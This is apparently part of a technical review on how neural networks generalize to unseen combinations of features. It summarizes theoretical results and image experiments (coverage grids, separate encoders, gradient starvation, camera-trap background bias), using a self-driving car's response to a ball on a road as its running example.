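The theory also deliberately excludes similarities between the features of items in the same hidden group, which would help most with the ball. Lippl and Stachenfeld exclude them because a model could use them to match the items without combining anything. A network that has learned the variable "child nearby" represents a ball rolling across a road and a child standing at the kerb similarly in that one respect, so what its later layers learned about the child carries over to the ball. The limits that Lippl and Stachenfeld proved apply to a network whose training never produces such a feature.

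### A preference for the lowest degree

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied which rule a network learns when several fit the training data. They used yes-or-no inputs, coded as $+1$ and $-1$. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products, such as $x_1$, $x_1x_2$ or $x_1x_2x_3$, and the degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. Among the functions that fit the training data, the one they call the min-degree interpolator has the smallest total squared weight on the products of the highest degree. Ties are broken by the weight on the next highest degree, and so on.

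In the ball table, let $x_1=+1$ mean a ball and $x_2=+1$ a road. Ignoring probabilities, the right rule is "danger if both are present", which is

$$\tfrac14(1+x_1)(1+x_2)=\tfrac14(1+x_1+x_2+x_1x_2).$$

In each of the three seen cells, at least one input is $-1$, so this expression is zero there. Replacing the $\tfrac14$ with any other number $\Delta$ gives another function that fits those cells equally well. The weight on the product $x_1x_2$ is $\Delta$, so the lowest-degree function has $\Delta=0$. That function is zero everywhere, so the car again does not respond to the ball.

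The lowest degree does not always mean a plain sum. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among three people, $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)$, with training data in which voters 1 and 2 never both vote no. The lowest-degree function that fits is

$$\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+2x_3-x_1x_3-x_2x_3).$$

When voters 1 and 2 both vote no, this equals $2x_3-1$. If voter 3 votes yes, the result is $+1$, so one yes vote outweighs two no votes.

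The preference for low-degree functions sometimes helps. In Ejaz and Bareinboim's traffic example, a car brakes when one signal shows walk, and the question is what it does when two do. If we ignore the random lapses and code each signal as 1 for walk and 0 otherwise, the lowest-degree function that fits is the sum of the signals, which is 2 when both show walk. If 1 means "brake", 2 presumably does too, which agrees with the rule "at least one signal" and not with "an odd number of signals".

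Preferring the lowest-degree rule also gives the right answer for the ball if "child nearby" is one of the inputs. Let $x_3=+1$ mean that a child is nearby, and suppose the training data cover every combination of the three inputs except those with both a ball and a road. The rule "danger if there is a child nearby and a road" is $\tfrac14(1+x_2)(1+x_3)$, which has degree two and does not involve the ball. Any other function that fits the training data equals this rule plus a multiple of $(1+x_1)(1+x_2)$, of $x_3(1+x_1)(1+x_2)$, or of both, which adds weight on $x_1x_2$ or $x_1x_2x_3$. The correct rule is therefore the lowest-degree one, and it extends to a ball on a road with a child nearby, but the network still has to infer from the ball that the child is there.

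Abbe and colleagues proved that training leads to the min-degree interpolator in three simple kinds of network, one with fixed random features and two that are linear. In experiments, Transformers (the architecture behind most language models) tended the same way. The results mainly concern inputs with many variables of which only a few matter, so the theorems don't cover the two-variable table, which just illustrates the idea. The preference is also weaker in some settings, such as with very large learning rates. A weaker preference alone would not make the car safer, because nothing in the three seen cells favours $\Delta=\tfrac14$ over $\Delta=-\tfrac14$.

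### Why recognition needs few combinations

Additivity prevents a model from predicting the child, but it makes the ball easier to recognise. Uselis and colleagues, whose experiments showed how little is gained from more images of the same combinations, also proved how few combinations can be enough. Their proof assumes a linearly factored representation, an internal code in which the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector for each part. For object $i$ in place $j$,

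$$\mathbf u_{ij}=\mathbf a_i+\mathbf b_j.$$

Suppose there are $n$ objects and $n$ places, and training shows each object in two places and each place with two objects, arranged in a loop: $(1,1),(1,2),(2,2),(2,3),\dots,(n,n),(n,1)$. According to the paper's Proposition 4.1, these $2n$ combinations are enough to learn a linear classifier that gets the rest of the $n^2$ combinations right. With 100 objects and 100 places, training would need only 200 of the 10,000 combinations.

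With four objects and four places, the loop could be as follows.

| | Lawn | Beach | Pavement | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ball** | seen | seen | | |
| **Dog** | | seen | seen | |
| **Cone** | | | seen | seen |
| **Scooter** | seen | | | seen |

The vector for a ball on a road follows from three combinations in the table:

$$\mathbf u_{\text{ball, road}}=\mathbf u_{\text{ball, lawn}}-\mathbf u_{\text{scooter, lawn}}+\mathbf u_{\text{scooter, road}}.$$

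The lawn and the scooter cancel, leaving the ball and the road. Because the loop includes every object and every place, a similar chain of additions and subtractions can be used to fill in every empty cell.

To build the classifier, Uselis and colleagues first recover the separate vectors for objects and places. They treat the $2n$ combinations as $2n$ independent equations for $2n$ unknown vectors, but one equation is redundant, because alternately adding and subtracting the equations around the whole loop gives zero. One could therefore add the same vector to every $\mathbf a_i$ and subtract it from every $\mathbf b_j$ without changing any sum. The error is easy to fix, because the proof also centres the vectors so that those for objects sum to zero, and likewise for places, which leaves only one solution.

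The last step assumes that differences between objects lie in separate directions from differences between places. A linear map can then remove everything that depends on the place and keep what distinguishes the objects. Every ball ends up at the same point, whether it was on a lawn or a road, and a linear classifier can separate that point from those for dogs, cones and scooters. This requires at least $2n-1$ dimensions, or 199 for a hundred objects and a hundred places, and Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail as the number of values grows. The proposition also assumes a factored representation, and how close trained networks come to having one has to be measured.

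The formula for the ball on the road has the same form as the one that predicted no danger in the two-by-two table. It works for recognition because the label "ball" depends only on the object, so the place can cancel out. The danger depends on the object and the place together. A linear output with weights $\mathbf w$ gives

$$\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf u_{\text{ball, road}}=\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf a_{\text{ball}}+\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf b_{\text{road}},$$

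which is a score for the ball plus a score for the road. With a suitable threshold, this sum could trigger an alarm only when both are present, but three safe cells give training no reason to set the weights that way. Further nonlinear layers could compute a separate term for the pair, and they would have no data from which to learn its value. Good recognition still helps, since a network that has already learned about children and roads can only apply that knowledge if it recognises the ball.

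### When the representation has to be additive

Proposition 4.1 shows that a factored representation is sufficient. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argued in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that it is also necessary if a model must meet three demands. They considered models that turn an image into a vector and then apply a linear readout to determine each concept, such as whether there is a ball. The first demand is that the vector space has room for every combination of concepts. The second is that a readout trained on any permitted set of combinations is right about every combination. The third, stability, is that the readout assigns the same probabilities whichever permitted set it was trained on.

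They proved that, for yes-or-no concepts and readouts trained by gradient descent on a standard classification loss, the vectors must then be sums of one vector per concept. Different concepts must also change the vector in orthogonal directions, so the change when a ball appears is at right angles to the change when the place becomes a road. Roughly, if the two directions overlapped, the best way to detect a ball would depend on which combinations were in the training set.

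With $k$ concepts, one version of the proof allows training sets made up of a starting combination and $k$ others that each differ from it in one concept, for a total of $k+1$. For ball and road, the starting combination could be an empty lawn, and the others a ball on a lawn and an empty road. These are the three seen cells of the table. A model that met the demands would recognise both the ball and the road in the fourth cell, a ball on a road. Its representation would also be exactly additive, so a linear readout for danger trained on the same three cells would miss the hazard.

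Stability is a strong requirement, because retraining a real network on different data nearly always changes its probabilities a little. The 2026 paper treats it as an idealisation, and real models can recognise many new combinations without meeting it exactly. The paper also describes a scene only as a list of concepts. Such a list can include a person and a cat without specifying which is on top, or a ball and a car without specifying whether the ball is in the car's path.

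### Interactions that the designer supplies

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow the parts to interact, on the condition that the model already has the right rule for combining them. They describe the process that generates the data as

$$f(z)=C\big(\varphi_1(z_1),\dots,\varphi_K(z_K)\big),$$

where each $\varphi_k$ handles one component and $C$ combines the results. In their experiments the components are two coloured shapes in a picture. Each $\varphi_k$ draws a shape, and $C$ puts one in front of the other. The shapes interact, because how much of the rear one is visible depends on where the front one is.

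They proved conditions under which the training data identify the component functions well enough to determine the output for every new combination. The model must use the same $C$ as the real process and reproduce that process's outputs exactly on the training data. Every value of each component must occur in training, though not in every combination. The training data must also be varied enough to reveal what each component does, which here means that every pixel of the rear shape must be visible at least once. The proof also needs some technical assumptions, such as smoothness.

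In the experiments, the networks received the position, shape, size and colour of both shapes and had to draw the picture. Training varied one shape at a time while the other stayed at, or close to, a base setting. Wiedemer and colleagues measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect picture and 0 for always drawing the average one. On new pictures of the kinds seen in training, an ordinary network scored 0.948 and one with $C$ built in scored 0.957. On all combinations, the ordinary network scored only −0.50, while the network with $C$ built in scored 0.951. When some positions of a shape never occurred in training, the errors appeared at exactly those positions. When part of the rear shape was always hidden, the score dropped to 0.589. The conditions are not strictly necessary, because a version with transparent shapes violated one of them and scored 0.979.

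In the ball example, the unknown part is $C$. If an engineer builds in the rule that danger requires both a nearby child and a road, the network only has to learn to detect each of them, but then the engineer has supplied the interaction. If the engineer builds in plain addition, the network will extend it consistently to the fourth cell and be wrong. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that in some domains, such as language, a model would have to learn $C$, but they leave open how it would do so.

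### Interactions learned by analogy

In *Learning by Analogy*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) let the model learn its interactions from other scenes. Their example is a peacock eating rice. Someone who has never seen this can imagine it after seeing a chicken eat rice, because both birds have beaks and the interaction is between the beak and the rice. In their theory, layers of hidden variables generate a scene, with general concepts such as "peacock" at the top and details such as "beak" further down. Each variable depends on a few direct causes, which can interact in any way, not just by addition.

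Suppose a model matches the real process on the training data. It will provably also get a new combination right if, for every hidden variable, the values that its direct causes can take in the new scene are all possible in some training scene. Different variables can rely on different training scenes, so the model can learn the peacock's tail from pictures of peacocks and the pecking from pictures of chickens.

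This generalizes the "child nearby" solution. Suppose danger has two direct causes, a nearby child and a road, and a loose ball has one, a nearby child. Scenes outside schools cover the causes of danger, and scenes in parks cover the cause of the ball. The theorem then applies to a ball on a road, although no training scene contained both. If the ball also affects danger directly, for instance because a child chasing it doesn't look for cars, then danger has three direct causes. No training scene includes all three, so the theorem no longer applies. Kong and colleagues conclude more generally that extending to new combinations is easier when each variable has few direct causes.

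The theorem concerns generating pictures from descriptions, which means reasoning from causes to effects. A driver has to reason backwards, from the ball to the child who lost it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a child is nearby are the usual odds for that kind of place, multiplied by how many times more likely a loose ball is when a child is there than when one isn't. A network could learn this multiplier in parks and use it on streets. If it carried over the final probability instead, it would probably overestimate the chance of a child on streets, where fewer children play.

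The model also has to discover variables such as "child nearby". Kong and colleagues proved that pictures with captions can be enough to identify the hidden variables and the connections between them under several conditions, one of which is that each picture contains enough information to work out the values of all its hidden variables. A picture of a ball beside a parked car does not meet this condition, because it can look the same whether or not there is a child behind the car. Video could supply the missing information, since the child may step out a second later, but the proof covers only still images.

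## Image and small-network experiments with combinations left out

Measuring how many combinations a network must be trained on before it can handle the rest requires exact control over the training data. Street footage doesn't allow this, because nobody knows every combination it contains. These experiments therefore mostly use simple pictures or artificial tasks in which the experimenter sets every property.

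### The grid design

The experimenter picks two properties, such as shape and colour, and gives each $n$ values, which makes a grid of $n^2$ cells. The network trains on images from some cells, and the experimenter tests it on the others. In the version Uselis and colleagues used in 2025, every value occurs in exactly $k$ training cells, so training uses $nk$ cells and the test uses the other $n(n-k)$. Coverage, the fraction of cells used in training, is therefore $k/n$.

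With four handwritten digits, four colours and $k=2$, the grid looks like this.

| | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | train | train | test | test |
| **1** | test | train | train | test |
| **2** | test | test | train | train |
| **3** | train | test | test | train |

The images in each cell differ in other ways, such as position and rotation. With 8 positions and 12 rotations, the eight training cells would hold 768 images. The network gives two answers for each image, one for the digit and one for the colour. A blue 0 is a fair test because training included 0s and blue digits but no blue 0.

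The test is hard because colour is useful evidence about the digit during training. Every blue training digit in the grid is a 1 or a 2, so a network that relies on colour will misread the blue 0. With $k=3$, colour is weaker evidence because each colour rules out only one digit. But the test images show exactly the digits that their colours ruled out, so a network that still uses colour can do worse than guessing. With $k=1$, each digit has a single colour, and nothing in the data shows whether the label "0" refers to the shape or to the colour red.

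### More images against more combinations

Uselis and colleagues used five main sets of images. They varied the digit and colour of handwritten digits, the size and hue of solid shapes, the size and orientation of hearts, the shape and orientation of invented sprites, and the species and background of computer-generated animals. They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, from random weights.

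A network's accuracy on new combinations changes during training, so the experimenter has to choose which version to report. Uselis and colleagues wanted to know what the networks are capable of, so they reported the version that scored best on the test images themselves, which a real developer couldn't do. This choice favours the networks, which makes their failures more convincing than their successes.

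The networks often failed on combinations left out of training. With three values per property and six of the nine combinations in training, they got nearly 100 per cent right on those six. On the other three, accuracy for the digit fell by about 78 per cent, to roughly 22 per cent. That is below the 33 per cent expected from guessing, which would make sense if the network had learned which digit each colour rules out. Every dataset also had a property for which accuracy fell much less, such as the hue of the solid shapes (17 per cent) and the orientation of the sprites (3 per cent).

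Uselis and colleagues found that four times as many images did little to help on grids with $n=3$ and $k=1$. They increased the training set from 7,500 to 30,000 images of the same three combinations, and to 120,000 for two of the datasets. This is weak evidence on its own, since with one colour per digit no number of images can separate digit from colour. A further experiment is more persuasive because it used photographs of real objects with $k=2$, which contained some information for separating shape from colour, and more photographs of the same combinations still did not help.

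Adding combinations did help, as the following accuracies on unseen combinations show.

| Images | Coverage | Training images | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 40% | 60,000 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Coloured digits | 80% | 60,000 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Sprites | 92% | 60,000 | 80.1% | 66.0% |
| Sprites | 92% | 120,000 | – | 57.3% |

Doubling the coverage of the coloured digits raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 29 points with the same number of images. The vision transformer, a Transformer adapted to images, did worse on the sprites with twice as many images. Uselis and colleagues concluded that ResNet-50 generalises better than the transformer, although the transformer was ahead on the digits at 40 per cent coverage. High coverage doesn't guarantee success. On the sprites, ResNet-50 still got a fifth of the answers wrong with only one cell in fourteen missing.

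### Three phases of feature learning

Uselis and colleagues examined the networks' internal representations at different levels of coverage to see why the networks failed. They first tested whether the features contained the necessary information by fitting a new linear classifier to them with examples of every combination, including those missing from training. They also measured how close each representation was to a sum of one vector per part, and whether the vectors for the two properties were at right angles.

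When training included less than about 10 per cent of combinations, the features were poor. Even the new classifier got less than 80 per cent right, and the network's own answers on unseen combinations were no better than chance.

Between about 25 and 75 per cent, the new classifier got everything right, but the network itself got only 60 to 80 per cent of the unseen combinations right. The features contained the necessary information, but the network's output layer, trained only on the familiar combinations, misclassified some of the new ones.

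Above about 75 per cent, the representations became close to additive, with an $R^2$ above 0.8, and the two properties had nearly perpendicular directions. Accuracy on unseen combinations then exceeded 90 per cent on most datasets. The boundaries are approximate, and Uselis and colleagues put the start of the middle phase at 25 per cent in one place and 10 per cent in another.

The middle phase matters for anyone inspecting a driving network. An engineer might fit a classifier to the network's features and find that it can detect a ball on a road. If the classifier needed examples of balls on roads to do this, its success doesn't show that the network's own later layers can detect the ball.

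By Proposition 4.1, two combinations per value are enough once the representation is additive, which means 20 per cent coverage for ten digits and ten colours. Learning such a representation from scratch took far more coverage in these experiments.

### Features from networks trained on large collections

A network might already have an additive representation from earlier training on other images. Uselis and colleagues tested this with DINO, a family of networks that learn from unlabeled images, and CLIP, which learns to match images to their captions. They kept these networks' weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on their features.

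The researchers assumed an additive representation and estimated the part vectors from two combinations per value. In every dataset, the best network then scored above 90 per cent on at least one property. No network was right about everything, but CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2, a later version of DINO, did best on properties such as shape, size and orientation.

They also trained ordinary classifiers on the features without assuming additivity. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier with two hidden layers on unseen combinations of sprites.

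| Source of the features | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, large vision transformer | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| CLIP, large vision transformer | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |

A linear classifier on the large DINO network's features reached only 86 per cent at the highest coverage, so some of the information was not available in additive form. Across the datasets, the pretrained networks all did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but all still improved as coverage rose. In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues again found partly additive representations in CLIP, DINO and a similar network called SigLIP, and the more additive networks tended to do better on unseen combinations.

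"Unseen" has a weaker meaning in these tests because the experimenters controlled which combinations the small classifier saw, but not which ones the large network had seen before. This could matter for animals on unusual backgrounds, which may well appear in a large collection of web images, but it hardly matters for invented sprites.

### A comparison of more than 5,000 networks

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image networks on six datasets. They chose each network's checkpoint by its accuracy on held-out images of combinations seen in training, which is closer to what people do in practice.

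The experiments also showed that results depend heavily on how much a test combination differs from those in training. Suppose an image has three properties, the object, the place and the light, and the test image shows a ball on a road at dusk. In a mild test, training includes balls on roads by day, balls on lawns at dusk, and other objects on roads at dusk, so only the complete triple is new. In a strict test, training includes no ball on a road in any light. Camposampiero and colleagues expressed the difference as a number $c$, the fewest properties that a test combination may share with its closest match in training. Here $c$ is 2 in the mild test and 1 in the strict one.

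Accuracy generally rose with $c$, even though the amount of training data and the number of combinations stayed the same. On two of the datasets, most networks scored close to 100 per cent whenever $c$ was at least 2 but did poorly when it was 1. This fits Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory, in which a model can reuse any smaller combination that it has seen. A high score on "new combinations" is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenters report how new the combinations were. No network did well when a test required property values that had never occurred in training.

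In the strict test, simple fully connected networks did worst. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, was the best of the ordinary networks. Training for up to 240 times as many steps brought no real improvement.

Networks pretrained on labelled photographs generally did worse than those trained from scratch, the opposite of what Uselis and colleagues found. The results probably differ because Uselis and colleagues kept the pretrained weights fixed, whereas Camposampiero and colleagues continued to train them on the new task, which can let a network learn the shortcuts in the new data. DINO and CLIP are also not pretrained on labelled photographs, and the two studies used different checkpoint rules.

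### Separate encoders for separate properties

Designs with a separate network for each property clearly performed best, beating ConvNeXt by 21.38 per cent on average. In an ordinary network, the same weights serve every property, so errors on colour also change the features used for shape. With separate networks, the shape network learns only from its errors on shape. The drawback is that the design grows with every additional property, because each one needs another complete network.

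Camposampiero and colleagues proposed Attribute Invariant Networks (AINs) as a cheaper version. An AIN computes its answer for property $i$ as

$$f_i(x)=g_i\big(m(h_i(x))\big).$$

Each property has its own encoder $h_i$ and output layer $g_i, while all properties share the large middle part $m$. Errors on colour therefore change the middle part but never the encoder for shape. In the experiments, each separate encoder was the first layer of ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. This added 6.4 to 16 per cent to the number of weights, whereas completely separate networks added 300 to 600 per cent.

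On average, the AINs scored 23.43 percentage points higher than the ordinary ResNet-18, but the gain varied widely. The table shows four of the six datasets. An answer counted as correct only if the network got every property right.

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | AIN | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (photographs of objects) | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN (figures from visual puzzles) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
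| Cars3D (rotated car models) | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR (scenes of simple solids) | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

Even with separate networks, more than half of the answers on the car models were wrong. A separate shape network can still use colour as a shortcut, and Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that neither design guarantees independence between properties. Both designs also require someone to list the properties in advance and label them in the training images.

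*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) makes a theoretical case for dividing a network into parts. In its simplified model of learning, an undivided network needs exponentially more examples as the number of input dimensions grows. If the right answer is a sum of functions that each depend on a few directions in the input, a network divided in the same way avoids this growth. In practice, the parts of a correctly divided network may not learn the right functions, so Boopathy and colleagues added a training rule to align the parts with the task.

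One of the functions in the sum could take both the ball and the road as inputs, but the network would still have to learn that function's value for the two together.

### Whether scale is enough

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) argued that a network doesn't need built-in divisions if it is large enough and trains on enough different tasks. They used plain fully connected networks, the kind that did worst in the image comparison.

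Each of their tasks is a function built from modules. There are $M$ modules, each a matrix of weights $\Theta_k$, and a task uses at most $K$ of them. Its output for an input $x$ is

$$f_{\mathbf z}(x)=\Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k z_k\,\Theta_k x\Big).$$

The number $z_k$ is the strength of module $k$, and it is between 0.5 and 1 if the task uses that module. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the matrix $\Omega$, which is the same in every task, turns the result into the output. The network being trained receives $x$ and a description of $\mathbf z$, and must predict the output. With 16 modules and at most three per task, there are 696 possible sets of modules. The test uses tasks that never occurred in training.

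The effects of the modules aren't additive. Suppose that, for some input, module A contributes 2 to a value inside the ReLU and module B contributes −1. After the ReLU, A alone gives 2, B alone gives 0, and the two together give 1. A network that added the separate results would predict 2. This makes the task harder than naming a digit and its colour, because the network has to learn how modules combine. Wiedemer and colleagues had built the combining rule into their model and left open how a model could learn one.

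With 16 modules and up to three per task, a sufficiently large plain network reached an $R^2$ of 1.00 on new tasks when it received the module strengths directly or in a sentence, and 0.97 when it received only examples of the task's inputs and outputs. Larger networks did better given enough data, although they also had more room to memorise the training tasks. The number of training tasks needed for an $R^2$ above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Redhardt and colleagues found the same patterns in a second family of tasks, where the network had to learn to act in a small grid world under combinations of rewards.

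They also proved that a network can approximate any such family with a number of units proportional to $M$, while memorising every task takes exponentially more units. They suggested that training tends to favour simple solutions, but did not prove that it finds the compact one.

### The coverage that scaling requires

These successes depended on which tasks were in the training data. Every module has to occur in training, and the modules must not split into groups that never occur together. For example, with the four objects and four places from the theory, training might show balls and dogs only on lawns and beaches, and cones and scooters only on pavements and roads. Every object and place occurs, but no training example links the two halves, so a network can't separate the effect of a road from the effect of the objects seen on it. Redhardt and colleagues proved that when the training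 tasks split like this, different rules can fit them equally well but give different answers on the other tasks.

Accuracy also dropped noticeably when a few modules were very rare, but not when a few were much more common than the others. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can memorise the few tasks that contain a rare module instead of learning what the module does. Balls are similarly rare in driving footage, which is another reason to train a car's vision on other data as well.

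Redhardt and colleagues and Uselis and colleagues both found that training on new combinations helps, but they mean different things by more data. Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations of modules, and their networks received fresh inputs throughout training, so examples of each combination were never scarce. Uselis and colleagues found little benefit from adding images of combinations that training already covered. This difference is easy to miss because the title of the Redhardt paper sounds like a rebuttal of Uselis and colleagues, as did the title of its first version, *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, even more strongly.

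Redhardt and colleagues always gave their networks a description that fully determined the task, whereas the image networks had to work out shape and colour from pixels, in data where each was evidence for the other. This difference probably explains part of the gap between the near-perfect scores of the plain networks and the poor results on images. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study incomplete or ambiguous descriptions, and that nobody knows which training sets would be sufficient for real data.

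They did find one link to realistic images. They gave four image generators requests such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt. To judge the results, they used a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text that gives text answers about images. The generators succeeded more often on the kinds of request whose separate parts a linear classifier could read from the generators' internal activity. The correlation was moderate to strong, with an $R^2$ between 0.49 and 0.76, but it doesn't show that the readable parts caused the success.

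### Why the required share depends on the size of the grid

The image networks became reliable when their training data covered 75 per cent of the combinations in small grids, but larger grids seem to need a smaller share. Covering 75 per cent would be unrealistic for driving, since even LAION-400M lacks most pairs of nouns and adjectives.

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports how well a robot carried out commands left out of its training. Each command combined a verb, an adjective and a noun, and training always covered a third of the possible commands. With 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns (180 commands), the robot succeeded at 85.1 per cent of those left out. With 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns (48 commands), its success rate fell to 29 per cent. Each verb occurred in about ten training commands in the larger set but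 only four in the smaller one.

Uselis and colleagues also found that accuracy rose when they added values to each property while keeping $k$ fixed, which lowers the share of cells in training. In Redhardt and colleagues' tasks, the share needed fell as the family grew. Evidence from text is less encouraging. In *-CFQ* (2020), where networks translate questions into database queries, new combinations remained difficult at every training size, although more data kept helping.

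For the ball, it is therefore more useful to ask how many different places balls appear in and how many different objects appear on roads. Large image collections show balls in many places and almost everything on roads. A network trained on them has a good chance of recognising a ball on a road even if none of the images shows one.

### What a left-out cell can test

The image grids measure the easier ability, which corresponds to recognising the ball. The right answers for a blue 0 are "0" and "blue", and the network has already learned to give both for other images. None of these grids has a label that is correct only for the pair, as "a child may follow" is for a ball on a road.

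The most successful image designs could make a label such as danger harder to learn. AINs work because the answer about shape should stay the same when the colour changes, but the answer about danger has to change when the ball moves from the lawn to the road. Redhardt and colleagues' tasks contain interactions, but the same rule produces them for every set of modules, so the network can learn it from other sets. Their definition of a compositional task deliberately excludes families in which each combination follows its own rule. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's context task, the context determines which feature counts, but this rule is also the same throughout.

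Labeling a ball on a road as dangerous would not be a fair test on its own, because the other cells would all be labeled safe, as in the two-by-two table. The correct answer has to follow from something else in training.

An experimenter could label any toy on a surface with traffic as dangerous, and leave only the ball on the road out of training. The training images would include scooters on roads and dolls in driveways, both labelled dangerous, and children playing with all the toys on lawns. If the network predicted danger for a ball on the road, it would have treated the ball like the other toys. Comparing it with a second network, trained on the same images but without any child near a ball, would show whether seeing children with balls affected the prediction.

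## Evidence that recognition depends on familiar surroundings

In the grid experiments, a digit's colour could mislead a network about its shape. The background of a photograph can similarly mislead a network about the object in it. A network that has seen balls almost only on grass may miss a ball on asphalt because it has learned to detect the grass.

### A ball detector that detects grass

Suppose a network has to decide whether a photograph contains a ball, and its 2,000 training photographs are as follows.

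| | Grass | Asphalt |
|---|---|---|
| **Ball** | 980 | 20 |
| **No ball** | 50 | 950 |

A network that reported a ball whenever it detected grass would classify 1,930 of the 2,000 photographs correctly, or 96.5 per cent. It would do about as well on new photographs from the same source, so a random test set would not reveal the problem. But it would miss every ball on asphalt and report a ball on every empty lawn.

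The ball's shape is a better guide than the grass because it identifies the ball every time. But grass is probably easier to learn, since it fills much of the picture with one colour and texture, while a ball may take up only a few dozen pixels.

Once the network has learned about grass, it has less reason to learn about balls. With the usual loss, $-\ln p$, each photograph pushes on the weights in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Before training, $p$ is about 0.5, so the 1,000 balls together push towards learning their shape with a strength of 500. A network that has learned exactly what grass predicts gives the right answer a probability of 980/1,030, or 0.95, for a ball on grass and 20/970, or 0.02, for a ball on asphalt. The combined push is then

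$$980\times\tfrac{50}{1030}+20\times\tfrac{950}{970}\approx 67,$$

which is less than a seventh of what it was. The network may still learn the ball's shape if training goes on long enough. If every ball had been on grass, and grass had never appeared without a ball, the push would have faded towards zero.

### How an easy feature slows the learning of a harder one

This effect is called gradient starvation. The gradient is the set of corrections that training makes to the weights, and the feature learned first leaves little of it for the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how common features slow the learning of rarer ones.

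Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it an exact definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data, and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0,$$

which means that strengthening feature $i$ leaves the network with a weaker response to feature $j$. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when the same examples contain both. The proof covers only two-class problems and networks whose internal features barely change in training, much like the kernel models in which Lippl and Stachenfeld found shortcut bias.

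Pezeshki and colleagues ran experiments on ordinary networks, one of which closely resembles the ball example. A ResNet-50 had to tell blond hair from dark hair in 162,000 photographs of celebrities, only 0.85 per cent of which showed blond men. It classified 94.6 per cent of photographs correctly overall, but only 40.4 per cent of those of blond men. The researchers then penalised large outputs instead of large weights, so that the network gained less from becoming more confident on the basis of one feature. A tuned version of this penalty raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2 per cent and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6 per cent.

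Another of their experiments is less convincing. A network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and each digit's colour matched its label in 80 or 90 per cent of the training images but in only 10 per cent of the test images. The network got 23.7 per cent of the test images right, while one trained on grey digits got 73.0 per cent. But the researchers had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape predicted the label only 75 per cent of the time. Colour predicted the label better in training, so even a perfect learner would have relied on colour when the two disagreed. The new penalty raised the test score to 68.4 per cent, but the researchers chose the settings using the test data.

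### Animals at new sites and elephants in living rooms

Two papers from 2018 showed how much image networks of the time depended on familiar surroundings. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used pictures from camera traps, which biologists fix in one place to photograph passing animals. The background hardly changes between pictures, so a network could learn that a particular bush usually means a coyote.

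"Recognition in Terra Incognita" used 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal, taken at 20 sites in the American Southwest. A network was trained on images from ten of the sites, then tested on images taken on other days at those sites and on images from nine new ones. The table gives the share of animals that the network misidentified.

| | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole image** | 19.1% | 41.0% |
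| **Image cropped to the animal** | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error rate more than doubled at new sites, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping the images removed most of the background and more than halved the errors, but the error rate at new sites was still 2.4 times as high as at familiar ones. New sites also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the background.

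Networks that had to find the animal and draw a box around it performed much better. Their score fell from about 77 to 71 per cent at new sites, and by less than one point when they could use the clearest frame of a short sequence. A car might likewise detect something on the road but fail to identify it as a ball.

More images from the same ten sites helped little. Accuracy on cropped animals at new sites was 80.6 per cent with a quarter of the images, 83.0 per cent with half and 83.4 per cent with all of them. Uselis and colleagues later found that extra images of familiar combinations also helped little. In Beery and colleagues' study, training on ten sites was no better than training on two or three, and they expected the gap to narrow only with many more than ten.

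Their paper includes an example close to the ball on asphalt. A commercial image-labelling service recognised a cow on an alpine pasture. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal.

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into others. When they moved an elephant around a picture of a living room, a leading object detector missed it in many positions and labelled it a chair in one. In some positions the elephant also made the detector miss a cup or a book.

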